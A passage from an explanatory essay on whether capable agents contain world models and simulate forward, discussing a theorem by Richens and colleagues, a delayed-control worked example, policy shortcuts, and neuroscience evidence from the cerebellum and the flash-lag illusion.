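| 101 | 0.045 | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 0.014 | 0.042 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must therefore encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of goals. But its model may be inaccurate for rare events. With p = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be 0.005, five times the probability. A robot can therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still estimate poorly how often someone knocks the ball.

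The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent sees the whole state. It also requires goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals it must reach with its next action while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

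A robot with stale observations doesn't see the whole current state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to cases like this. For a constant delay, the original theorem may already be enough. Treating the last observed state and the pending actions as one augmented state turns the delayed process into an ordinary one, whose state the agent can fully see. An agent that is good at many long goals in that process should therefore encode the one-step probabilities, which are what it would need to simulate forward.

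Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also treat the agent as a function that returns an action for each history and goal, and they don't account for how long the computation takes. Their theorem therefore shows that a sufficiently general agent has the information it needs to simulate forward, but not whether it ever does so.

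### Acting directly on old observations

A few lines of algebra show how an agent can have a model without running it. In the worked example with A = 1.1 and a delay of three steps, the controller predicted the state and multiplied the result by −1.1. Multiplying out the formula gives

u[t] = −1.4641 x[t] − 1.1 u[t−1] − 1.21 u[t−2] − 1.331 u[t−3]

A controller that stores only these four numbers chooses the same actions. For an observation of 10 and pending actions of −1, −1 and −2, it chooses −9.9, as before, without computing the predicted state, 9. The numbers still contain the model, since dividing −1.21 by −1.1 gives A.

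Modelling, predicting and planning can't be separated in this controller, because each stored number depends on both the dynamics and the goal. The same can be true of learned policies. Karamzade and colleagues trained a policy on the last known state and the pending actions. It never computes the agent's current state, and it did better than forward simulation on some tasks and worse on others.

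*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a similar trend, in which some newer models predict future observations and actions together. This blurs the line between predicting the world, simulating interactions and generating actions. Such a model may produce a forecast and a plan at once, without the three separate stages that Ruthenis describes. It may also predict only what matters for the action. For example, a robot deciding which side of a post to reach for doesn't need the ball's exact position.

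Ruthenis allows for shortcuts like these, but argues that a shortcut from observations to distant states still depends on the steps in between, even if the agent doesn't compute them. Someone can infer an event from a news article without thinking about witnesses and editors, but the inference depends on how witnesses and editors behave. His argument is plausible for the four-number controller, whose numbers come from the same dynamics that a simulation would use. But it weakens the original proposal, because forward simulation then describes what a good policy takes into account and is only sometimes a procedure that the agent carries out.

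Simulating forward makes it easier to adapt when circumstances change. Suppose the warehouse robot instead uses a table with the best move for each of its 102,400 augmented states. If the delay increases from five steps to six, it needs a new table with 409,600 entries. A robot that simulates forward can keep its world-model and run it for one more step. If a corridor closes, the simulating robot can change one part of its world-model, while the table may have thousands of wrong entries. The table is faster as long as nothing changes, because looking up a move takes almost no time. The shorter delay also leaves the robot less to predict.

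The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and proposed that an agent needs no internal model at all, because the world is its own best model. As Richens and colleagues recount, he believed that intelligent behaviour could emerge from agents that keep reacting to what they perceive. Reacting quickly shortens the interval an agent would have to simulate. But a robot can't observe in advance where the ball will be when the gripper closes, so either the remaining delay has to be short enough to ignore or the robot's reactions have to compensate for it.

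### Evidence from brains

People and animals catch moving objects even though their nerves are slow. If a person's visual information is a tenth of a second old, a ball moving at 2 m/s is 20 cm ahead of where the person last saw it. Successful catching shows that the brain compensates for such delays, but not how, because a forward simulation and a learned rule could produce the same catch.

In *Is the Cerebellum a Smith Predictor?* (1993), Chris Miall and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, contains two models. As in Smith's controller, one quickly predicts what a movement will feel and look like, and the other delays that prediction until the real feedback arrives. The brain can then compare the two and use the difference to correct the movement and improve the first model. This would let the brain control the arm without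 waiting for feedback.

The proposal explains how prediction and learning could work together, but Smith's original controller can't be an exact match for every movement. That controller fails for most unstable systems, and a standing person is unstable because a body that starts to lean falls faster and faster. A brain that used a predictor to stay upright would also have to carry its latest observation forward, as the full prediction formula does.

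The flash-lag illusion offers another kind of evidence. A light flashes exactly beside a moving object, but viewers see the flash lagging behind it. Romi Nijhawan, in *Motion extrapolation in catching* (1994), explained this as forward simulation, in which the visual system shifts the moving object ahead to make up for its own delay but can't do the same for a flash it didn't expect.

If this is right, an object that suddenly reverses should appear to overshoot the turning point, because the brain would briefly continue the old motion. David Whitney and Ikuya Murakami found no such overshoot, and in *Latency difference, not spatial extrapolation* (1998) they suggested that the brain processes moving objects faster than flashes. David Eagleman and Terrence Sejnowski proposed a third explanation in *Motion integration and postdiction in visual awareness* (2000). They found that where viewers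 see the object depends on how it moves during roughly 80 ms after the flash. On this account, the brain would work out afterwards where the object had been, rather than predict where it will be.

Defenders of extrapolation reply that when an object reverses or stops, new signals from the eye may overwrite the outdated forecast before the viewer becomes aware of it. The theory is then compatible with the missing overshoot, but harder to test. The illusion is therefore weak evidence that people see a simulated present. It is even weaker evidence about catching, because the brain could guide the hand with a prediction that the person never sees.
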